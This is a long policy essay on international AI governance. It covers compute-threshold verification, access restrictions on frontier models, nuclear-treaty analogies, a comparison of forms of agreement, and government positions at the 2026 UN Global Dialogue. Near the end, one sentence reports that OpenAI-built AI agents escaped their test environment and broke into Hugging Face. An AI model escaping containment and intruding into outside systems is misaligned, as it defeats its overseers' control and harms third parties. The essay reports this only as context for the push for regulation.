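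Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare any training that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. A good chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, which are hard to hide. With 1,000 chips in a warehouse, it would need almost eight years. But if chips became ten times faster, 1,000 of them could finish in less than ten months. Better training methods would have a similar effect, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

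Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method with three parts. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on. The developer keeps training records detailed enough to prove to an inspector that the recorded training produced the snapshots. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can stockpile chips secretly. The second part resembles a tax audit, in which the inspector compares a company's books with its bank statements.

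Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, wanted several independent verification methods in case one fails. They described six: one uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. By contrast, the chemical inspectors could begin with methods that chemists already used every day.

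All of this concerns the making of a model. Once it is finished, anyone who has the file can easily copy it, and no inspector can count the copies. In that respect, AI is more like a germ than like uranium. Ravindran made the same point about open models, which he said would make it difficult to control the spread of side effects from frontier AI. Under a treaty, inspectors could perhaps verify that a company had tested its model before release, but not that nobody, anywhere, was misusing it.

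Even with good devices, two rival governments would have to let inspectors into buildings full of commercial and military secrets. Ravindran told Singh that safety diplomacy was "obviously" harder to get right than safety research.

### Restriction without a treaty

Companies and governments have already begun to restrict AI without a treaty, yet people who fear a "non-proliferation" regime assume that a treaty would create an exclusive club.

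In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The organisations were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's reason was at least partly sound. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting weaknesses, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

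Countries outside the selected group had the same weaknesses in their software but no access to the model. Ravindran described this problem to Singh. The model's name is missing from the passage, but the details fit Mythos. He said that anyone who moves faster than the attackers can use such a system to repair software first, but that India has to rely on "someone else's frontier model" to do it. He also thought that some open-weight models already had significant capabilities of the same kind, so attackers might not need access to the restricted model.

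The original restriction did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government ordered that foreign nationals be blocked from two Anthropic models. Restricting access by nationality is much closer to what critics of the NPT fear than Anthropic's earlier approach of choosing its customers on safety grounds.

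China took a step in the same direction on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites and apps. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would have simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

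An Indian company that runs a downloaded Chinese model could keep it, but its ability to download the next one might depend on a licence from Beijing, just as its use of Claude can depend on an order from Washington.

These restrictions are milder than the nuclear ones and don't hold as well. The public waited about two months for a model of Mythos's class, whereas the NPT has kept its list of five nuclear-weapon states for more than half a century. But a country that the NPT shuts out can read the treaty and see why. A hospital in Nairobi that loses access to a model because of an American order has no rule to cite and nobody to appeal to. For countries like Kenya, the choice is between restrictions that two governments and a few companies impose as they see fit and restrictions under an agreement they helped write.

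### The dilemma for countries that do not build AI

A treaty strong enough to stop misuse would probably have to limit what everyone else can do with AI. Its drafters would have to deal with open-weight models first, because users can remove their safeguards. But for a country that cannot build its own models, open-weight models are also the best protection against losing access to AI. Ravindran seems to recognize this difficulty. In one conversation, he called open-source models a "net positive" for safety but also said they made control difficult.

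A softer treaty might leave ordinary uses alone and limit the most sensitive ones to vetted users. Anthropic already does something similar by letting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply to use its strongest models with fewer safeguards. But vetting favours applicants the vetters know.

Suppose that 10,000 honest biologists apply for such access. Of these, 8,000 work at famous institutions, mostly in rich countries, and the reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of them, or 80 people. The other 2,000 work at places the reviewers have never heard of, and the reviewers wrongly refuse 6% of them, or 120 people. The overall error rate is only 2%, but the second group makes up a fifth of the applicants and three-fifths of the mistakes. Although nobody meant to discriminate, a university in Laos that wants to study a local fever is more likely to be wrongly refused than a famous institution.

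The benefits are shared more evenly, since an engineered epidemic would also reach Laos, which has fewer hospital beds. A poor country therefore has good reason to want the treaty and to examine its terms closely. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that India is not yet at the frontier and so has more immediate concerns, such as spreading the use of AI and coping with the consequences. At the UN in September, while other leaders were asking for oversight of frontier models, Jaishankar called for greater inclusion of the Global South, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026).

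### Access in exchange for safeguards

The usual proposal for escaping the dilemma comes from the NPT, under which a country accepts inspections and gets the technology in return. For AI, a government might let outsiders check how its laboratories used a frontier model, and the supplier's government would promise not to cut off access without stating a cause. The nuclear version has a long record, and India is the most instructive case.

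In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. The suppliers had relied on India's promise, with no inspectors to check it. They responded by forming a group to coordinate their export rules, and India lost most of its nuclear trade for a generation.

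The bargain that ended this isolation was better designed. India separated its civil reactors from its military ones and opened the civil ones to inspection, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their rules. It did not have to give up its weapons or join the NPT. Yet foreign reactor companies still held back, largely because an Indian law of 2010 exposed them to claims after an accident. India eased its liability rules only in late 2025. By June 2026 foreign suppliers were looking to NTPC, India's largest power company, for partnerships, according to Khan Global Studies. India had waited almost 18 years after gaining the right to buy for a serious prospect of new reactors, which would be a very long time in AI.

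India got its exemption because it had built the technology anyway and was too large to ignore. Ravindran now hopes it can join the two leading countries in AI in much the same way. Bangladesh or Kenya could not have won such an exemption. If countries gain access to AI through similar exceptions, those that most need a fair rule will benefit least.

Iran joined the NPT, and its case shows that inspectors can detect a breach but cannot make a government comply. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared. The agency's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and later referred it to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Civilsdaily. In a memorandum with the United States to end a war, Iran agreed to dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, as summarised in Legacy IAS Academy's *The Hindu UPSC News Analysis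 For 19 June 2026* (2026).

A supplier can't take back an AI model once a country has downloaded it, just as Canada couldn't take back the plutonium. But if the country uses the model over the internet, the model stays on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can keep records of its use and withdraw access within minutes. That makes cheating by the buyer less dangerous, but it also leaves the buyer with little protection if the supplier breaks the bargain. The buyer would therefore need a written promise of continued supply and somebody other than the supplier to judge disputes.

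Another option is to leave most AI unrestricted and control the steps that turn a design into a weapon. A person with a dangerous design still has to obtain the materials, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check what their customers want it for. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats industry in a similar way. The duties would be the same in every country, and the university in Laos could keep its model. This approach would do nothing about hacking, where the finished weapon is software, and it would fail if a few DNA companies did not check. But for biological and chemical weapons, it would address much of Ravindran's concern without requiring poorer countries to give up any AI.

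## What kind of international agreement would meet the case

Ravindran's four premises describe four different problems, and an international agreement that solves one may not help with another. Governments have so far mostly chosen non-binding forms, and both documents from Ravindran's working group are non-binding.

The rule in the health ministry example required sellers of medical AI to test it in every language they offer it in and to show the buyer the results. That rule is convenient for comparing the forms of agreement, starting with the least binding.

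### Shared resources and the Trusted AI Commons

A shared resource is a collection of tools, data or case studies that is open to anyone and optional to use. MLCommons, which leading AI companies fund, already maintains benchmarks and test suites for the industry. Ravindran told Singh that MLCommons was working on tests for under-represented languages, and took it as evidence that rival companies can cooperate on safety.

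The Trusted AI Commons would do similar work with government backing, mainly for poorer countries. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, the commons will include tools for evaluation and auditing, benchmarks, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. India will host a small secretariat, an informal steering group will meet twice a year, and volunteers will contribute the material. Participating countries will have no compliance obligations.

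Ravindran wants the Commons because people who deploy AI in poorer countries lack suitable tests, and often lack a clear idea of what safety would mean there. A benchmark designed for a city hospital with specialists on call is of little use to a rural clinic. Some researchers have built better tests, but these are scattered and hard to find. The Commons would collect them, and the OECD has agreed to feature them in its own repositories.

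The Commons had not launched by 19 June 2026, when Ravindran said that it would be "announced soon" and that gathering material had started. It is unclear whether it has opened since.

Its main weakness is the lack of money to develop new tools. Ravindran hopes the collection will reveal gaps and researchers will then fill them. But a collection of existing tools will be fullest where tools are already plentiful. The health ministry needs tests only in its own languages, and it might find none of those but a dozen in English. A modest fund for new test sets would probably help the ministry more than further endorsements of the Commons.

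Officials also need the authority to act on what a test reveals. Even with a perfect test, the ministry's official must be able to delay the contract. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* argues that technical tools are necessary but that trust also depends on institutions, law and politics.

### The guidance note

Guidance notes are advice that governments may ignore. The one from Ravindran's working group lists subjects for national AI policies to address. It borrows principles from the Indian guidelines he helped to write and, like them, covers enablement as well as regulation.

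A government working through such a list might ask how people should report accidents involving AI. It could answer with a new law, a telephone line or a decision to leave the matter to existing regulators. Ravindran described India's guidelines as one example of how a country could turn the note's general advice into its own policy. He told Singh that the note was not a framework, because no country could put it into effect as it stood, although Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) calls it a "flexible framework".

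He also said that nobody had really produced this kind of document before, which is an overstatement. In 2021 UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which suggests what governments should do in policy areas such as health, education and the environment. The newer note differs more in who produced it. Ravindran stressed that people in the Global South had contributed a lot to it and that AI companies had not written it.

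Accounts differ on what the 22 countries endorsed. Singh and Organiser say it was the guidance note. CPPR says it was the Commons, and also lists UNICEF as an endorser. It names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain among the countries, and notes that the United States was absent. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, has separate entries for the note and the Commons. But the summit declaration describes the note as belonging to the Commons, so the governments may have endorsed both together.

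The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complains that guidance on AI is "outpacing implementation" and that nobody has settled who is responsible for making it work. Ravindran's note is open to the same complaint. It could help a health ministry that had never thought about language tests, but not one that had already asked the company for them and heard nothing back.

### Company pledges

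Pledges bind a little more than guidance because a company that breaks one has broken its own promise. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the February summit. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregate information about how people use their systems, so that governments could see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

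Ravindran called the commitments a "reasonable achievement" but said the process was "unfortunately sidetracked when two companies declined to sign". He did not name the companies. Their refusal is a little surprising, since he also said the organisers had kept the guarantees "lightweight".

He cared most about the first promise. He argued that a government cannot predict how AI will change jobs unless it knows which industries use AI and for what, and that only the companies have that information. This is a good reason to want the data, but also to be cautious about it, because the companies will decide how to group the figures and what to leave out.

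The second promise is the closest existing match to the language rule, but the company chooses the languages, does not have to show the buyer anything, and faces no penalty for doing nothing. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, says companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework. That framework is also voluntary.

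An earlier set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dealt with more serious dangers. The 16 companies that signed them at the Seoul summit in 2024 promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote in September 2026 that voluntary self-regulation by frontier developers was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He is probably right about the most dangerous uses, where one company that breaks its word could do great harm. Still, pledges have advantages over treaties, because governments can get them in months and they apply directly to the companies. Breaking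 them can also have legal consequences in some countries. American regulators, for example, can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers.

### Political declarations

Each of the four AI summits has produced a political declaration without legal force, and the New Delhi Declaration is the most widely supported. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when it came out on 21 February. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

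The wording helps to explain the number. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text, and the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" what their working groups had produced. Singh and colleagues counted 15 mentions of AI safety in the Bletchley Park summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, which used the phrase "secure and trusted AI" instead.

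The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but accepted this one. But its delegate in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, repeated that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. A text is unlikely to constrain a government much if that government can endorse it while rejecting its whole purpose.

Declarations can still have practical results when they give people work to do. After Bletchley, several countries founded AI safety institutes, and Bengio's report on AI risks also came out of that summit. Countries could similarly use a declaration to ask the institutes to develop language tests. Without such a task, the ministry in the example could only quote the declaration to the company.

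### Technical standards and mutual recognition

A technical standard describes in detail how to do something. For the language rule, it would specify how many patients to include for each language, who judges the answers and how to report the mistakes, so companies could no longer meet the rule with ten easy cases.

Standards are voluntary unless a law requires companies to follow them or a buyer, such as a ministry, writes them into a contract. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. These rules would cover a scanner with built-in AI more clearly than a chatbot that a hospital uses over the internet.

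The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including by assessing risks and keeping records, and outside auditors can certify organisations that comply. It does not set an accuracy level for any product, so a certified company could still sell the health ministry a system that fails in the local languages.

More detailed standards take years to write. European standards bodies missed their deadline for the standards that companies need under the AI Act, which was a main reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Poorer countries are also at a disadvantage in standards committees, because members usually pay for their own experts to attend and a country with few AI specialists cannot easily spare one.

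Mutual recognition of tests goes a step further. Two governments agree to accept each other's test results, so a laboratory in one country can check a product against the other country's rules. The countries can keep different rules. Recognizing tests is much less demanding than mutual recognition of rules, under which a country must admit any product that is legal in the other and so loses the freedom to be stricter.

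Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda each require a test in Swahili, and that each test costs $40,000. A company that expects to earn $30,000 in Uganda will stay away if it has to pay for a separate test there. If Uganda accepts the Kenyan result, the company can enter at almost no extra cost, and Uganda does not need its own laboratory as long as it trusts Kenya's.

No two countries appear to have a full agreement of this kind for AI, but the legal basis exists in Europe. The AI Act allows testing bodies from outside the EU to certify products if their country has signed an agreement with the EU. In a related field, Singapore and Finland have recognised each other's security labels for smart devices since 2021. Laboratory accreditation bodies around the world also accept one another's work under what they call a mutual recognition arrangement. A similar arrangement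 for AI would fit Ravindran's phrase "agreements and arrangements" and would not need a treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. The usual model is the 1985 ozone treaty, in which states promised little more than to cooperate. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set firm limits on particular chemicals.

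The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed within months.

States that ratify the convention must make sure public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have a way to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and people whose rights a system has seriously affected must be able to complain. Each state must also report regularly to a conference of the parties. The conference has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

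The duties are weaker where private companies act on their own behalf. A state must address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's rules to companies or take other measures. National security is exempt. A hospital purchase like the one in the example would probably fall under the convention if the hospital is public, but the convention does not specifically require tests in the patients' languages.

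Signatures alone also do not make the convention binding, whatever its legal form. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It did not reach that number in its first year, and it is unclear whether it has since.

The convention's design is close to the minimum rules that Ravindran reportedly wants, because every party may protect people more than the text requires. Its membership fits his argument much less well. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it. None was African, and only Israel and Japan were Asian. India took no part, and it could join only after the convention enters into force and only if all the existing parties agreed to invite it. A treaty negotiated this way could protect people in non-developer countries, but their governments would have to accept a text that others had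 written.

### A treaty with inspection

The most binding form of agreement combines legal duties with outside checks that states obey them. No such treaty exists for AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, draw encouragement from how governments have dealt with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

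Inspecting for compliance with the language rule would mean visiting the developer and repeating the tests, which would be thorough but hardly worth the cost for every hospital product in every language. Inspection makes more sense for a few large developers and a few grave dangers, as with weapons treaties.

### "Prescriptive at the global level"

It is unclear which of these forms Ravindran wanted. His advice to Singh against global prescription has yet to be reconciled with the "globally agreed set of minimum regulations" in Ease My Prep's notes. The podcast and the newspaper piece came out three days apart, but the conversations may have been further apart, and either could have come first.

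The two statements may be compatible. In the first, Ravindran was explaining why the guidance note did not tell governments what to put in their national AI policies, which is a separate question from what a seller must show a buyer. India and Kenya could both require language tests even if their policies on training, computing and liability were completely different.

He may also have wanted rules that oblige every country to deal with a subject without telling it how. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, each member is legally required to submit a national plan but decides for itself how far to cut emissions. An AI agreement could likewise require every country to have a system for reporting accidents but leave the design open. In effect, governments would have to answer the questions listed in the guidance note.

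If "regulations" is the coaching company's word and he used a softer one, such as "norms", there may be no conflict to explain.

The statements do conflict if he meant detailed regulations that every country must pass, such as the same licensing system for high-risk AI. He had told Singh that such regulations would neither attract support nor work, so he would have contradicted himself or changed his mind.

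The first reading seems the most likely. It requires no error by the coaching company, and it suits his concern for countries that lack regulators, which could use a rule for sellers straight away. But when Singh asked what the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, should do differently, Ravindran asked for more actionable outcomes and more resources to carry them out. Someone eager for global rules might have mentioned them then, which is some evidence against this reading. His answer about a binding treaty in his lifetime is missing, but even that might not have settled the matter, since expecting a treaty is different from wanting one.

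His diplomatic objection is harder to answer than the question of wording. If 22 countries endorsed the guidance note and 90 endorsed the declaration, fewer than a quarter of the declaration's supporters also backed a note that required nothing of them. Some of the others may not have belonged to the working group, but this level of support is not encouraging for an agreement that would impose duties.

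A rule for sellers might do better than these numbers suggest. Most governments have no large AI companies to protect, so they would lose little under the rule and gain information they want. Opposition would come mainly from the few countries that export AI, a smaller but much more powerful group than the countries that would resist rules for their own national policies. Buyers could start without the exporters.

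### Which form suits which premise

An agreement's subject matters as much as its form, which determines how firmly it binds. This is clearest for the second premise. Countries that pool medical data need to agree on who owns the resulting model and who pays for the computers, and a binding treaty that ignored these questions would help them no more than a declaration would. The New Delhi charter on sharing AI resources covers the right subject but is voluntary, and so are contributions to the proposed UN fund, for which Guterres suggested $3 billion, according to South Centre.

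The middle of the range looks most useful for the first and third premises. Standards and mutual recognition reduce repeated work for companies, and governments that cannot run the tests themselves can use the same results. A short framework convention could add a legal duty to disclose those results. Only the fourth premise clearly needs something like inspection, and it concerns far fewer companies.

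A government can combine several forms of agreement. It could take a test from the Commons, follow a standard when running it, accept a neighbour's results and belong to a convention that obliges the seller to cooperate. The table therefore covers each form separately, on the assumption that the agreement's drafters have chosen the right subject.

| Form | Differing laws slow innovation | Keeping AI at home concentrates power | Weak regulators leave people exposed | People misuse AI to make weapons |
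|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Offers common tests, but each country keeps its own paperwork | Spreads tools, but not computing or ownership | Gives officials a test, but no power to demand results | Helps honest developers find dangers, but does not stop dishonest ones |
| Guidance note | May bring policies closer together, but leaves every difference legal | Can warn against the strictest data rules, but cannot prevent them | Helps a government write a policy, but not enforce it | Leaves the problem almost untouched |
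| Company pledges | Leave the laws as they are | Can promise wider access, which the company may withdraw | Can produce tests in more languages, but only those the company chooses | Can bring safety tests before release, as long as companies keep their word |
| Political declaration | States a common aim, but changes no law | Can promise to share resources, but does not pay for them | Gives officials something to quote | Can start joint research, but creates no duties |
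| Technical standards | Remove much duplicate work, but not differences in strictness | Make it easier to combine data and switch supplier, but do not share out the profits | Give officials a requirement to put in contracts, which someone must still check | Can define tests for dangerous abilities, but do not make anyone run them |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Ends repeated testing, but leaves the rules different | Does little, since it concerns finished products | Lets a small country rely on a neighbour's laboratory, if the laboratory is good | Does little, since attackers do not submit products for testing |
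| Framework convention | Can settle definitions and basic duties, but leaves enforcement to each country | Can set terms for sharing data, but needs a later agreement on money | Saves governments from writing basic rules, but not from applying them | Can oblige states to outlaw misuse, but cannot show whether they do |
| Treaty with inspection | Does little for ordinary products | Can guarantee supply in return for inspection, but may also reserve AI for a few countries | Costs too much for most everyday systems | Can check large developers, but not every copy of a model |

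## How governments have responded

Since June 2026 most governments have said they want to cooperate on AI, and the UN now has a forum where they can discuss how. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, refuses to let the UN govern AI, and many developing countries want money and training before they take on new duties. By early December UN members had scheduled more talks but had not agreed on common rules.

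### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a note from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number of countries at more than 170. Both figures are a big improvement on 2025, when 118 countries took no part in the major discussions.

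The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the AI divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Under the safety theme, the United Nations listed the "interoperability and compatibility" of national approaches. Rules are interoperable if a company that complies with one country's rules can comply with another's without starting again, so this item was the closest to Ravindran's concern about regulatory fragmentation.

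*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six months of earlier consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting with an argument much like Ravindran's first premise. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said that "a patchwork of incompatible rules" raises costs, divides the world and "protects no one". That last claim is too strong, because a strict national law can protect people at home whatever other countries do. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to evaluate their risks. Later in the session, the Panel presented its report, and the members on stage included "Ravi from India", who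 must have been Ravindran.

Ministers had only three minutes each to speak, but Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, gave one of the clearest reasons for shared rules. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the transcript of the second day, she said African entrepreneurs find it hard to expand across borders "when every market has a different rulebook". She was thinking mainly of Africa, where 49 countries adopted a joint declaration on AI in 2025. Neighbouring countries with similar markets may be able to agree on rules long before the whole world can.

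Thailand's digital minister called fragmentation the greatest risk to trust in AI and offered his country as a place to test common principles. Chile proposed a network of "sandboxes" with common rules, where companies can try out AI products under supervision.

Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" and described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". A rule that obliged every government to set up an AI regulator would conflict with that position, because many could not afford one. The language rule for sellers of medical AI might be compatible with it, since the government would only have to check that the company had complied.

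The meeting made no decisions and was not designed to. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of its two co-chairs, told delegates at the start that the aim was to understand their differences better, not to eliminate them. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the meeting "called for" a global governance system, but such calls came from speakers and committed no government to anything.

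One practical result was that UN agencies launched an expanded directory of the help they offer with AI, listing more than 1,000 initiatives. UNESCO's speaker said that 623 initiatives are for capacity building and that only 87 initiatives involve more than one UN body. A ministry looking for training may therefore have to approach several agencies separately. Guterres also said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a new network on capacity building.

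### What the co-chairs concluded

Tammsaar and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at New York University. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw:

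- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and the protection of children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

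A government could accept all four and still oppose minimum rules. The co-chairs recommended more coherence among existing initiatives, which supports Ravindran's concern about differing laws, but they did not list a common set of requirements among the points of convergence. They also wrote that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators would still have to settle what the rules cover, which problems come first and who is in charge.

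Child safety may be the easiest subject to start with. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can access, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. Three weeks earlier, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, had made their own child safety commitments. According to Tanner and colleagues, these included moving from isolated national regulations towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. The American government has therefore joined six others in calling for common rules on this one subject.

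### The United States

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Consensus means that no country insisted on a vote. Six months later, the United States voted against the appointment of the Panel's 40 members and called the Panel "significant overreach". The appointments went ahead because no country has a veto in the Assembly.

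The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to Geneva, where she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Her superior, Michael Kratsios, was blunter at the UN Security Council in September, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

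This position is consistent with American policy at home. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A president who won't require American companies to get licences is unlikely to let an international body require them. The government also has an interest in opposing global rules for frontier models because they would fall mostly on American companies.

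The United States does make international agreements about AI when it can choose the subject and the partners. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals, had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June, where 34 other countries also joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting. Its vice-president spoke in Geneva and praised both the initiative and the meeting.

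Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models. This gives Washington leverage, because a country that fears losing access has reason to hesitate before supporting rules that the United States opposes.

### China

China supports a larger role for the UN and is building an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way to help other countries develop their own AI rather than as an exclusive club.

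Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion in which experts noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. The experts thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The export controls that China drafted in October could make some of that help less dependable.

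China's support for the UN has required little of it so far, because no UN text limits what Chinese developers may do. Its response to a proposed duty on all AI exporters, including Chinese ones, would be better evidence of its position than its speeches are.

### The European Union

Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke in Geneva for the EU and its member states. He described the AI Act as uniform, risk-based rules that intervene only when a risk is too high, and offered to share Europe's experience. He did not propose a treaty or ask other countries to copy the Act, and he admitted that "we don't know everything".

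This modesty was sensible, since the EU was about to postpone most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. But the EU has a commercial reason to want compatible rules elsewhere. If other countries adopt similar requirements, European companies can reuse their paperwork abroad, and their foreign competitors face similar costs.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems and work with foreign partners. Such institutes could make it more realistic for countries to accept each other's tests, because a government that can repeat a few of another country's tests has to trust the results less.

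### The G77

The G77, a group of 134 developing countries, usually speaks at the UN as "the G77 and China". It helped to create the Panel and cares a great deal about its independence. At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said the Global South knows what it means to depend on systems it "did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". Uruguay, speaking for the group, said it had supported a representative body that would give governments evidence relevant to policy.

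Members of the group want different things from an agreement. Chad's minister said his country has no general framework for AI and asked for financial cooperation that takes account of each country's means. Mohamed Menfi of Libya pointed out that Africa has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres, and refused to let others exploit African data without benefit to Africans. The Maldives, which has about half a million people, asked the leading countries to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall".

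These speeches support Ravindran's description of the problem more than his remedy. Chad is the kind of country his minimum rules are meant to protect, but its minister gave more attention to money and infrastructure. He may have judged that a rich country is more likely to pay for a training programme than to accept obligations for its companies. Chad might also gain more from the training, as the Panel's health examples suggest.

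### India's government

India endorsed the G77's statement on 19 June and added its own. Parvathaneni told the Panel to keep to its mandate and asked it to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI. He also wanted it to avoid "political negotiation or policy prescription".

Ravindran, who also wants to start with the benefits of AI, would probably agree with all of this. Three days later, writing in a personal capacity, he proposed a policy in a newspaper. In its statement, India asks only for governance that is inclusive, development-oriented and responsive to the Global South, and does not mention minimum rules or a treaty.

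In Geneva, Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, spoke about capacity gaps and about consensus at the UN. Consensus lets India, like every other government, block rules it dislikes. If all 193 UN members must accept a text, the United States can stop it. Ravindran's minimum rules would then have to wait until the US government changed its mind, or be so weak that it didn't object.

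The two positions probably differ because India has other options. It hopes to build leading models, as its foreign minister made clear in September, and it has a large market to bargain with if it needs access to foreign ones. Strict global rules might make it harder for India to build its own models, and it has less need of them to get access to others. Ravindran also hopes India will catch up, but his argument for agreements is mostly about countries that will never do so.

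### From September to December 2026

Pressure for an agreement grew in September, mainly because of the danger that AI systems would do harm nobody had asked them to do. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Ravindran had played down this danger in June, when he focused on people who misuse AI and called existential risk an overused term.

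On 14 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers to call for urgent action against "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). The letter creates no duties, but he sent it directly to companies, which would not normally be part of a treaty negotiation.

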